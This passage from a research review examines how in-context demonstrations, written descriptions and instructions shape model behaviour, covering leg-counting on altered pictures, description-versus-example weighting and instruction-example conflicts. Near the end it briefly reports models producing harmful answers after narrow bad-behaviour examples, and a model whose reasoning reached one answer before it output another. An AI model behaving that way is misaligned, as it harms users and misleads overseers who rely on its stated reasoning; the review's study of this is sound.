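The scoring rejected any answer without curly brackets. If demonstrations helped only by showing a model this format, they should have raised scores on both kinds of picture, because the questions and the format were the same for both. On colours and signs, the 32-billion-parameter model had little room to improve on ordinary pictures, because it already got more than 90% of them right. It had more room on ordinary pictures testing spatial relations, where it started at 83%, but it did not improve.

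The model can't have merely learned to avoid its usual answer either. A model that avoided the usual colour and guessed among the other five would score about 20% on altered animals, but the 32-billion-parameter model scored 96.7%.

The 8-billion-parameter model, by contrast, improved more on ordinary pictures than on altered ones in the tasks on signs and spatial relations, which does look like learning the format. Its loss of 11.5 points on object direction is harder to interpret. The objects face up or down in all of that task's altered pictures and in none of its ordinary ones, so the task can't separate the effect of an unexpected pose from that of an unusual answer.

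### How large the gains are

Some of the figures for the 32-billion-parameter model are inconsistent. The leg-counting task had 110 altered pictures and 90 ordinary ones, so a gain of 32.6 points on the altered pictures and a loss of 7.0 on the ordinary ones should average to a gain of 14.8. The reported average is 20.7, which would require a gain of about six points on ordinary pictures. The figures for the 235-billion-parameter model have the same problem, so the apparent harm to ordinary counting may be an error. Over all five tasks, the reported gain of 9.7 points would imply a gain of about 24 points on altered pictures, not 15.1. With either set of figures, the gain was far larger on altered pictures than on ordinary ones.

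Wang, Wu and colleagues also report that five models of about 30 billion parameters, each from a different family, gained between 9.7 and 30.3 points on ordinary and altered pictures combined. The next table compares these overall gains with gains calculated from the paper's task results, weighted by the number of pictures.

| Model | Reported gain | Gain calculated from the tasks |
|---|---|---|
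| Qwen3-VL 32B | 9.7 | 10.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 11.5 | 11.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 15.5 | 2.3 |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 18.3 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 30.3 | 19.6 |

Without demonstrations, the totals for the last three models are much lower than the task results imply. If the task results are right, two of the five models barely improved. Qwen3.5's gain is large on either calculation, but nearly half of the gain calculated from the task results came from object direction, where accuracy rose from 28.3% to 72.8%. On simple drawings, where the model had no expectation to overcome, its direction score rose from 15.0%, slightly below chance, to 99.9%, so the demonstrations must also have cleared up some confusion about the question or the answer format.

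Results also depended heavily on which demonstrations were used. With 16 demonstrations, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL averaged 53.7% on leg counting, with a standard deviation of 14.6 points across the ten sets. Larger Qwen3-VL models kept improving from 16 to 32 demonstrations, but Qwen3.5 and InternVL3.5 got worse beyond about 8 to 16. The researchers suggest that some prompts exceeded 100,000 tokens. That seems too high, at least for Qwen3-VL, which turns each picture into 256 tokens and so needs only about 8,000 for 32 pictures.

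### What the demonstrations have to contain

Wang, Wu and colleagues tested which part of a demonstration helps by giving the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL different kinds of demonstration before the leg-counting questions.

| Demonstrations (16, except in the first row) | Accuracy on leg counting |
|---|---|
| None | 32.1% |
| Animals, with leg counts | 54.4% |
| Drawn shapes, with the number of shapes | 43.5% |
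| Animals, with leg counts but no questions anywhere in the prompt | 38.9% |
| Animals, with their colours | 34.6% |
| Blank pictures, with leg counts | 28.4% |
| Traffic signs, with their shapes | 25.2% |

A longer prompt isn't enough to raise accuracy, because adding blank pictures and traffic signs lowered it. Drawn shapes produced about half of the full gain, although they contradict nothing the model knows about animals. Strictly, they don't show the model whether to count an animal's legs or recall the usual number, since it could count the shapes and still rely on memory for the animals. Practice at counting seems to have carried over to the animals. However, the shape prompts used numbers from 1 to 8, so they may also have made unusual numbers seem more likely as answers.

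Shuffling the labels among the demonstrations tests whether a model uses the pairing of pictures and answers. With 32 shuffled demonstrations, the largest Qwen3-VL fell from 81.1% to 57.5%, while the 2-billion-parameter version barely changed, from 63.7% to 63.4%. Small models reacted just as weakly to flipped text labels. The researchers shuffled labels only for simple drawings, so the result doesn't show how wrong labels would affect answers about altered animals.

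In another test, the researchers put a sentence such as "Dogs typically have 4 legs" before the final question. Without demonstrations, this lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 33.0% to 28.9%. Adding 16 demonstrations still raised it to 51.0%, close to the 53.7% it reached with 16 demonstrations and no such sentence.

Demonstrations moved the models' attention from parts of the image that represented the animal's identity to parts that represented its legs or colour. When the researchers blocked the identity parts and gave no demonstrations, the 32-billion-parameter model's leg-counting accuracy rose from 32.1% to 46.3%. Blocking the same number of other parts lowered accuracy to 28.2%. Recognising the animal therefore seems to cause some of the errors.

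### Revealing an ability or teaching one

Wang, Wu and colleagues conclude that demonstrations help a model use an ability it already has but do not reliably strengthen a weak one. They tested this with 450 pictures of 8 to 16 drawn shapes. These pictures don't contradict what models expect, but models have trouble counting that many objects. Demonstrations helped with some numbers of shapes but not others, and they lowered accuracy with 10 and 15. Demonstrations also helped less with altered animals when there were four or five legs to count than when there were fewer.

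These results fit the conclusion, but they cover only short prompts. A model might still learn to count better from hundreds of examples or from fine-tuning. It is also hard to tell from a model's answers alone whether it has an ability it isn't using. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) looked inside a small model, LLaVA-OneVision, that could not tell four-legged animals from five-legged ones. It was right 49.7% of the time, about chance, and answered "4" for nearly every five-legged animal. Yet a simple classifier trained on the output of the model's image-processing component told the two apart 95.3% of the time.

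The information had therefore reached the model. But the classifier was trained on about 5,600 labelled pictures, so its success does not prove that the rest of the model could turn that information into a count. Demonstrations are better evidence of this because they change the model's own answers.

Vo and colleagues had also tried demonstrations and concluded that they do not help. The researchers used only two, one of a normal four-legged animal and one of a five-legged animal. The table shows how often two OpenAI models gave the right number of legs for altered animals and how often they gave the usual number. In the last row, the prompt also included a statement that the labels were verified and a warning that the test animal had an unusual number of legs.

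| Prompt | o4-mini, right | o4-mini, usual number | GPT-4.1, right | GPT-4.1, usual number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 0.2% | 97.3% | 9.5% | 79.7% |
| Two demonstrations | 1.8% | 80.5% | 25.3% | 70.7% |
| Two demonstrations and a warning | 8.3% | 13.0% | 60.8% | 30.4% |

A gain of nearly 16 points from one ordinary and one altered example is substantial, so the conclusion fits o4-mini but not GPT-4.1. In its written reasoning, o4-mini sometimes doubted the labels. With the warning, it mostly stopped giving the usual number but still rarely gave the right one. Similarly, examples with rotated news labels weakened the default without establishing the new rule.

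Wang, Wu and colleagues attribute the weak results to too few demonstrations and too little variety in their answers. That is plausible, since their prompts had up to 32 demonstrations with between one and five legs. But they did not test o4-mini or any other closed model, so it is unknown whether 16 examples would have changed o4-mini's answers.

### Other experiments with pictures

An experiment with toy objects, about which models have no facts to recall, is closer to the experiments on reviews. In *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities*, Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) showed models a green cube called a "dax" and a yellow sphere called a "fep", then asked for the name of a yellow cube. The three models, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, generally chose the name by shape rather than colour, and this preference was stronger with pictures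 than with written descriptions. With descriptions, they also tended to follow whichever property came first. The feature a model follows by default can therefore change when the same examples appear in a different form.

Allen and colleagues also gave Gemini 1.5 three examples of one category, which varied either only in colour or only in shape. The model relied somewhat more on shape when the colours varied and more on colour when the shapes varied, as it should, but the results were noisy, and three examples are too few to show how this reliance changes with the number of examples.

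Older studies give mixed evidence on whether more example images help. *What Factors Affect Multi-Modal In-Context Learning?* (2024) found little overall benefit from adding demonstrations, and performance on some tasks declined after three. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found large gains from up to almost 2,000 demonstrations in closed models but none in open ones such as Llama 3.2-Vision. The Princeton results show that newer open models can benefit, at least on tasks where a model's expectations interfere with its answers.

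In *From Introspection to Best Practices*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) reversed the answers to questions about images, such as whether a picture contains two cats. Small models did not follow the reversal when given four or eight randomly chosen demonstrations, but they did when the demonstrations' text resembled the test question. The models may have been copying answers from close matches, which may also explain some many-shot results on text. Copying is less likely to explain the Princeton gains, because those demonstrations were not chosen to resemble the test pictures and drawn shapes also improved leg counting.

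In the Princeton study, about eight disambiguating examples in a prompt of 16 were enough to shift a large model substantially. In the experiment on reviews, the same mix barely moved text-davinci-002 from sentiment to punctuation. The two experiments used different models, but their tasks also differed. Counting legs and naming colours are familiar tasks, and the question itself asks for them, so the demonstrations only had to reinforce a rule that the prompt already stated.

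Wang, Wu and colleagues did not vary the ratio of altered to ordinary pictures in the prompt. They later added more altered pictures to the test set, but this did not change the examples the model learns from. A prompt with sixteen ordinary pictures would be a useful comparison, because it would show the model the answer format without favouring counting over recall. Replacing those pictures with altered ones a few at a time would show how many altered examples the model needs before it starts to count.

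## Experiments that weigh examples against a written description

Most real prompts describe the task in writing, often alongside examples. In the GPT-3 experiment on reviews and other texts, an instruction shifted the instruction-tuned model about as much as eight disambiguating examples did, but didn't help the base model. That comparison used only one number of examples. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) measures more generally how many examples a description can replace.

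### A description as imaginary examples

In their main task, the prompt lists whole numbers drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 60, and the model predicts the next one. The best guess is the mean of the curve, which the model isn't given. The written description is an extra sentence about this mean, for example that it came from another bell curve, centred on 510 with a standard deviation of 30.

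The average of four listed numbers would locate the mean equally well, because its standard deviation is 60/√4, or 30. The description is therefore worth c = 4 imaginary examples, all equal to 510. An ideal learner averages them with the real ones:

$$\text{prediction} = \frac{c\,m + n\,\bar{y}}{c+n}$$

Here m is the centre given in the description, n is the number of real examples and ȳ is their average. If m is 510, c is 4 and the real examples are 548 and 431, the prediction is (4 × 510 + 2 × 489.5)/6, or about 503. The description's share of the total weight is c/(c + n). Nguyen and colleagues varied how specific the descriptions were by stating a standard deviation of 60, 30 or 10, which gives c = 1, 4 or 36.

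| Real examples | Weight of description, c = 1 | c = 4 | c = 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 32 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| 64 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.36 |

The imaginary examples here come from a sentence in the prompt, whereas those of the ratio-matching learner in the theory section came from training. For a learner that chooses between two fixed rules, the number of examples a description replaces would depend instead on the assumed rate of wrong labels. If an instruction multiplies the odds for topic by 1,000, it replaces about three disambiguating examples when that rate is 10%, and about 17 when it is 40%.

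### How models weigh the two

To measure how much a description helps a real model, Nguyen and colleagues first recorded the model's error with 1 to 64 examples and no description. They then added the description to prompts with one, two or four examples and calculated how many extra examples would have reduced the error as much. The next table shows the median over the three prompt lengths, from 200 tasks.

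| Predictor | c = 4, no reasoning | c = 4, reasoning | c = 36, no reasoning | c = 36, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 1.9 | 3.3 | 10 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 5.8 | 35 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.5 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 35 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 2.7 | 3.5 | 5.5 | over 60 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2.7 | over 60 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | not tested | 3.3 | not tested | 28 |

The ideal learner scores 3.5 and 34.6 on the same tasks, slightly below 4 and 36 because of sampling and interpolation. Without reasoning, no model got a third of the ideal value from the precise description. With reasoning, most came very close. Two values are over 60 because those models' accuracy without a description stopped improving at around 32 examples, so no number of examples in the test could match the description. These values don't mean that the models did better than ideal.

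A larger run tested six open models without reasoning on 2,000 tasks. With one example, most of the models gave the vaguest description too much weight, and all of them gave the most precise one too little. The ideal weight on the description rises from 0.50 for the vaguest to 0.97 for the most precise, but Phi-4's weight fell from 0.82 to 0.74 and OLMo 2's stayed at about 0.7. With four examples, the ideal weight on the most precise description is still 0.90, but in their written answers the models gave it between 0.18 and 0.44.

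Vague descriptions can reduce accuracy in long prompts. With 64 examples and a correct description worth only one example, gpt-oss-20b was about as accurate as it was with seven examples alone. The gap is large partly because the model learned slowly from examples, so a small rise in error corresponds to losing many of them. Even so, with 64 examples in the prompt, the description should have had only 2% of the weight and made almost no difference.

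Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether the reasoning models used the stated precision or only benefited from a more accurate centre. They gave the same precise descriptions but stated a standard deviation of 30 instead of 10. The ideal value fell from 34.6 to 13.7, and the values for GPT-6 Sol, Opus 4.6 and Gemma 4 fell to between 11 and 14, so these models use the stated precision.

The near-ideal results depend on the description stating its uncertainty formally, as a bell curve. When the description instead gave the mean as one number "±" another, Haiku 5.5 mostly repeated the first number, even with reasoning. With four examples and the vaguest description, it gave the description a weight of 0.93, when the ideal was 0.20. Ordinary instructions are closer to the "±" wording than to a stated bell curve, so the near-ideal results probably overstate how well models balance instructions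 and examples in everyday prompts.

### Descriptions that are incomplete or may be wrong

In the number task, a description and examples are substitutes, since both carry the same kind of information. They can also make each other more useful. Nguyen and colleagues show this mathematically for a task with d unknown quantities that the learner must estimate from examples. A description of precision c leaves an error of d/c, and t examples leave an error of about d/(t − d − 1) if the learner knows little else. The two are equal when

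$$t = c + d + 1$$

With five unknowns and c = 100, the description is worth 106 examples. The table compares it with two weaker descriptions of the same precision.

| Description | Worth before any examples | Worth after 100 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Covers all five unknowns, certainly right | 106 | 103 |
| Covers all five, 10% chance of being about the wrong task | 4.7 | 83.5 |
| Covers three of the five, certainly right | 3.2 | 44.0 |

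A 10% chance that the description is wrong removes most of its initial value, because an ideal learner can't yet tell whether it applies and has to hedge. Examples show whether it fits, and when it does, the learner can use its precision. The partial description also gains value with examples, because they fill in the two unknowns it leaves open, which cause almost all the error at first.

Reasoning models can make this check if the prompt contains enough information. In the number task, the researchers warned that the precise description had a 10% chance of being wrong, in which case every mean from 100 to 999 was equally likely. They made it wrong at that rate, which reduced its ideal value from 34.6 examples to 5.0. The description was worth 4.8 examples to GPT-6 Sol, 5.0 to Opus 4.6 and 3.2 to Haiku 5.5. Without reasoning, it was worth only about 1 to GPT-6 Sol and Opus 4.6. When the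 researchers instead gave a 50% chance of error and said only that the mean would then be "unknown", most of the reasoning models put about half their trust in the description, whatever the examples showed.

A second task is closer to the experiments on competing features. The model sorts office messages into folder A or B by a hidden rule that uses two of six properties, such as whether a message requests a payment or concerns travel. There are 60 possible rules. A specific note says that messages in A must request a payment and that the other property is travel, which leaves two rules. Any sorted message that requests a payment shows which of the two is correct. Half of all messages request one, so two sorted messages are enough to identify the rule three times in four.

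That note alone was worth 3.7 extra examples to the ideal learner. Alongside two sorted messages, it was worth 11.4 to the ideal learner and, with reasoning, 9.9 to Haiku 5.5 and 9.5 to GPT-6 Sol. A broad note that named only one of the two properties was worth nothing by itself and 1.4 examples with two sorted messages. A note narrows the choice of rules, so examples that would have settled little without it can determine which rule is right.

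### Instructions unlike those in training

An instruction may also use words that the model doesn't connect with the task. Tong and colleagues give the example of "revert", which means "reply" in Indian English but "undo" in most of the code a model has read. They call an instruction unsupported if training never paired it with the intended task, even if the words themselves were common. In simplified form, their bound on the error of an ideal learner is

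$$\text{error} \lesssim \beta e^{-\alpha N + S}$$

As before, N is the number of examples and α is the evidence in each. The new term S measures how far the unfamiliar wording pulls the learner towards other tasks. S is fixed when the prompt uses one unfamiliar instruction throughout, so enough examples will overcome it. But if every example comes with a different unfamiliar instruction, S can grow with N, and adding examples may not help.

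Tong and colleagues tested two Qwen3 models on a sum whose answer was 1345. In one set of prompts, up to 50 demonstrations used "×" in place of "+". The models' confidence in the right digits was low at first and recovered as examples accumulated. In another set, each demonstration used "×", "/" or "−" at random, and confidence stayed low and unstable. A single rule, to add the numbers and ignore the symbol, fits every demonstration in both sets, so the difference comes from how the models process the prompts. But the experiment used only one sum, and the researchers can't verify what was in the models' training data.

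A description can sometimes help where examples alone do not, by breaking an unfamiliar task into familiar parts. Tong and colleagues trained small networks on three operations (adding 1, doubling and subtracting 3, each taking the remainder after division by 17) but never on all three combined. With only examples of the combined task, the error was about 96%, no better than guessing, whether the prompt had one example or 64. When the networks followed a plan that named the three steps, with examples of each step, the error fell from 46% with one example to under 1% with 64. When two of the steps in a plan of the same length were unfamiliar, the error stayed near 90%.

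### Examples added to a definition

A few examples may add almost nothing to a definition that already conveys the rule. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) studied yes-or-no criteria for judging texts, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. One model labels texts by a criterion, and a second model infers the rule from the labelled texts and writes it down. The first model then labels new texts by the reconstructed rule. The score is the information that the two sets of labels share, at most one bit per text.

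For 449 criteria, the researchers added four labelled examples, two for each answer, to the first model's definition. The score rose by an average of 0.006 bits in the two larger models, Qwen2.5 14B and a 70-billion-parameter Llama, and fell slightly in three smaller ones. In one of the larger models, 42 criteria improved by more than the noise, and in the other, 43 did. Only four improved in both, the number expected by chance.

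A small gain is expected here because the model itself labeled the four examples, and its own labels could not correct any misreading of the definition. Labels from a person who understood the criterion differently would have added new information. The result shows that examples are redundant when they repeat the model's existing interpretation of the definition, but it provides little evidence about examples that would change that interpretation.

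Examples can still help a model carry out an instruction it already understands. In *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026), a test of models that take audio input, one example raised Phi-4-Multimodal's compliance with an explicit format rule from 60% to 99%, while accuracy on the tasks hardly changed. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) reports that, for very simple instructions, three examples increased the share of acceptable answers in only 12 of 20 models.

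Adding examples can even worsen a model's performance. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026), the best number of examples ranged from zero to eight across five models. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 0.91 out of 1 with no examples to 0.64 with two, while GPT-4o mini rose from 0.84 with none to 0.90 with eight.

### When the instruction and the examples conflict

Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, set instructions against examples. A user tells the model how to answer every question in a conversation. The researchers then write in 1 to 50 replies, presented as the model's own, that all do something else. In some tests the instruction asks for a fixed phrase, such as "USA" when the earlier replies say "EU". In others it asks for a full response, such as a translation into Russian when the earlier replies are translations into French.

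The table shows how often some of the 13 models followed the instruction, averaged over all conversation lengths. The crossover is the first length tested at which a model followed the instruction half the time or less.

| Model | Fixed phrase | Crossover | Full response | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | none by 50 | 70% | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 16 | 67% | 22 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 10% | 1 | 57% | 43 |
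| Kimi K2 | 13% | 2 | 54% | 11 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 1 | 32% | 6 |
| Hermes-4 70B | 2% | 1 | 4% | 1 |

At the crossover, the instruction and the contrary examples are about equally strong, so the number of examples at that point is another measure of the instruction's strength. It took about 20 contrary responses to override a one-sentence instruction in Opus 4.6, but only one to override the same sentence in Hermes-4. General ability explains little of this difference, since scores on a hard science test did not correlate significantly with how well the models followed the instruction.

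Models seem to follow an instruction more reliably when the answers in the examples vary. In a follow-up with three models, sorting questions into "science" and "humanities" gave results like those for fixed phrases, even though the model had to read each question. Writing varied facts on a set topic, unrelated to the question, gave results at least as good as those for full responses. Camassa and Shiller suggest that short, repeated outputs encourage copying. Most experiments on features and flipped labels use one-word labels, so the fixed-phrase results probably better indicate how well a model would follow an instruction in those experiments.

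A model's existing preferences also affect whether it follows a written instruction. Opus 4.6 followed fixed-phrase instructions 87% of the time when they agreed with its trained values or with the facts, and 6% when they didn't. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) describes a similar effect in small models. Given an unusual instruction that conflicted with the normal task, they still produced the normal answer, even with no examples contradicting the instruction.

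As in the number task, reasoning made the models follow the written description more often. It raised Hermes-4's average from 2% to 68% on fixed phrases, and GPT-5.2's from 57% to 92% on full responses. But Hermes-4 sometimes reached the instructed answer in its reasoning and then gave the other one.

A single example can outweigh a written description. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told Qwen2.5 14B to read one word as another, using 870 pairs of words. After a redefinition such as "letter" for "mouse", the model gave "letter" an average probability of 59% as the last word of a sentence about a cat chasing something small and grey. Adding one ordinary sentence about a mouse eating crumbs made "mouse" the preferred answer again. A sentence that used "letter" in the new sense added almost nothing to the effect of the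 redefinition, and without the redefinition neither kind of sentence had much effect.

The prompt told the model to answer questions according to the redefinition, but not what to do if a later sentence used the words in their ordinary sense. The model may have taken such a sentence to mean the redefinition no longer applied. An instruction can also state which source should take priority. *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (2026) gave models examples of bad behaviour in one narrow area, and with 16 examples, between 1% and 24% of their answers to other questions were harmful. This rate fell when the models were told to prioritise safety and rose when they were told to prioritise the context.

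None of these tests combines an instruction that names one feature, such as sentiment, with a growing number of examples labelled by another, such as topic. In the conversations that Camassa and Shiller wrote, the contrary examples looked like the model's own earlier replies, and the instruction was further from the final question in longer conversations. A model might give more or less weight to examples labelled by a user. Repeating the instruction just before the final question would show how much of the examples' advantage comes from their position.
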